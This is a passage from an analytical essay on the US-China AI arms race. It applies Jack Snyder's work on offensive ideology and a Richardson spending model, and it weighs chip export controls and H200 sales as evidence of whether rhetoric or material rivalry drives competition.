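The first country spends about 33 units and the second about 27. The second country made no mistake, but it spends a third more than before because it is responding to the first country's real weapons.

Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that an AI arms race is not inevitable. His earlier work explains how countries can come to believe they must strike or build first even when the technology does not require it. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), he studied the German, French and Russian armies before the First World War. Their commanders planned to attack although modern firepower favoured defenders, partly because offensive plans suited the armies' own interests and gave them more independence from politicians. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), he described how groups that profit from expansion form coalitions and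 persuade the public that threats are growing and that attack is the safest defence.

Applied to AI, Snyder's work suggests that governments should examine why they believe the first mover would have a decisive advantage. If that belief comes mainly from companies and agencies that benefit from a race, better outside advice might weaken it. But if the technology does give the first mover such an advantage, exposing those interests would not end the race.

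### The case that rivalry came first

A supporter of racing can reply that rhetoric did not create the rivalry between the United States and China. The two countries disagree over Taiwan, compete for markets and prepare for a possible war in which AI would be useful. In Richardson's model, conflicts like these are why each country would spend 10 units even if its rival spent nothing. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American export controls of October 2022. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came before most American speeches about an AI race.

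But the model also shows how both explanations can be right. If neither country responded to the other, each would spend 10. If each added 90% of its rival's spending to that 10, instead of half, each would spend 100. The original reasons for rivalry would be the same in both cases. Alarming language can therefore make governments react more strongly to an existing rivalry, even if it did not create the rivalry.

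Several kinds of evidence would help to tell how much the language matters:

- *Timing.* If talk of a race drives Chinese policy, changes in spending and secrecy should follow American speeches and restrictions. If material causes drive it, many changes should come earlier or follow advances in the technology.
- *Reasons given in private.* Internal Chinese documents might show whether officials who wanted a faster programme cited American statements, or mainly economic and military needs.
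- *Response to restraint.* If the United States softened its policy and China did the same, the earlier rivalry was at least partly a reaction. If China sped up, the case for a material cause would be stronger.

Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China partly tested whether China wanted its own chips only because American controls had cut it off. If so, the new supply should have reduced its effort to build them. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own, AsiaOne reported.

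That could mean that China would have pursued independence in chips whatever the United States did, or that Chinese officials learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on a supplier that might cut them off again. The US government gave them another reason to worry about this on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, when it tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. If Chinese officials did learn that lesson, a later American government could not undo the controls' effect simply by lifting them.
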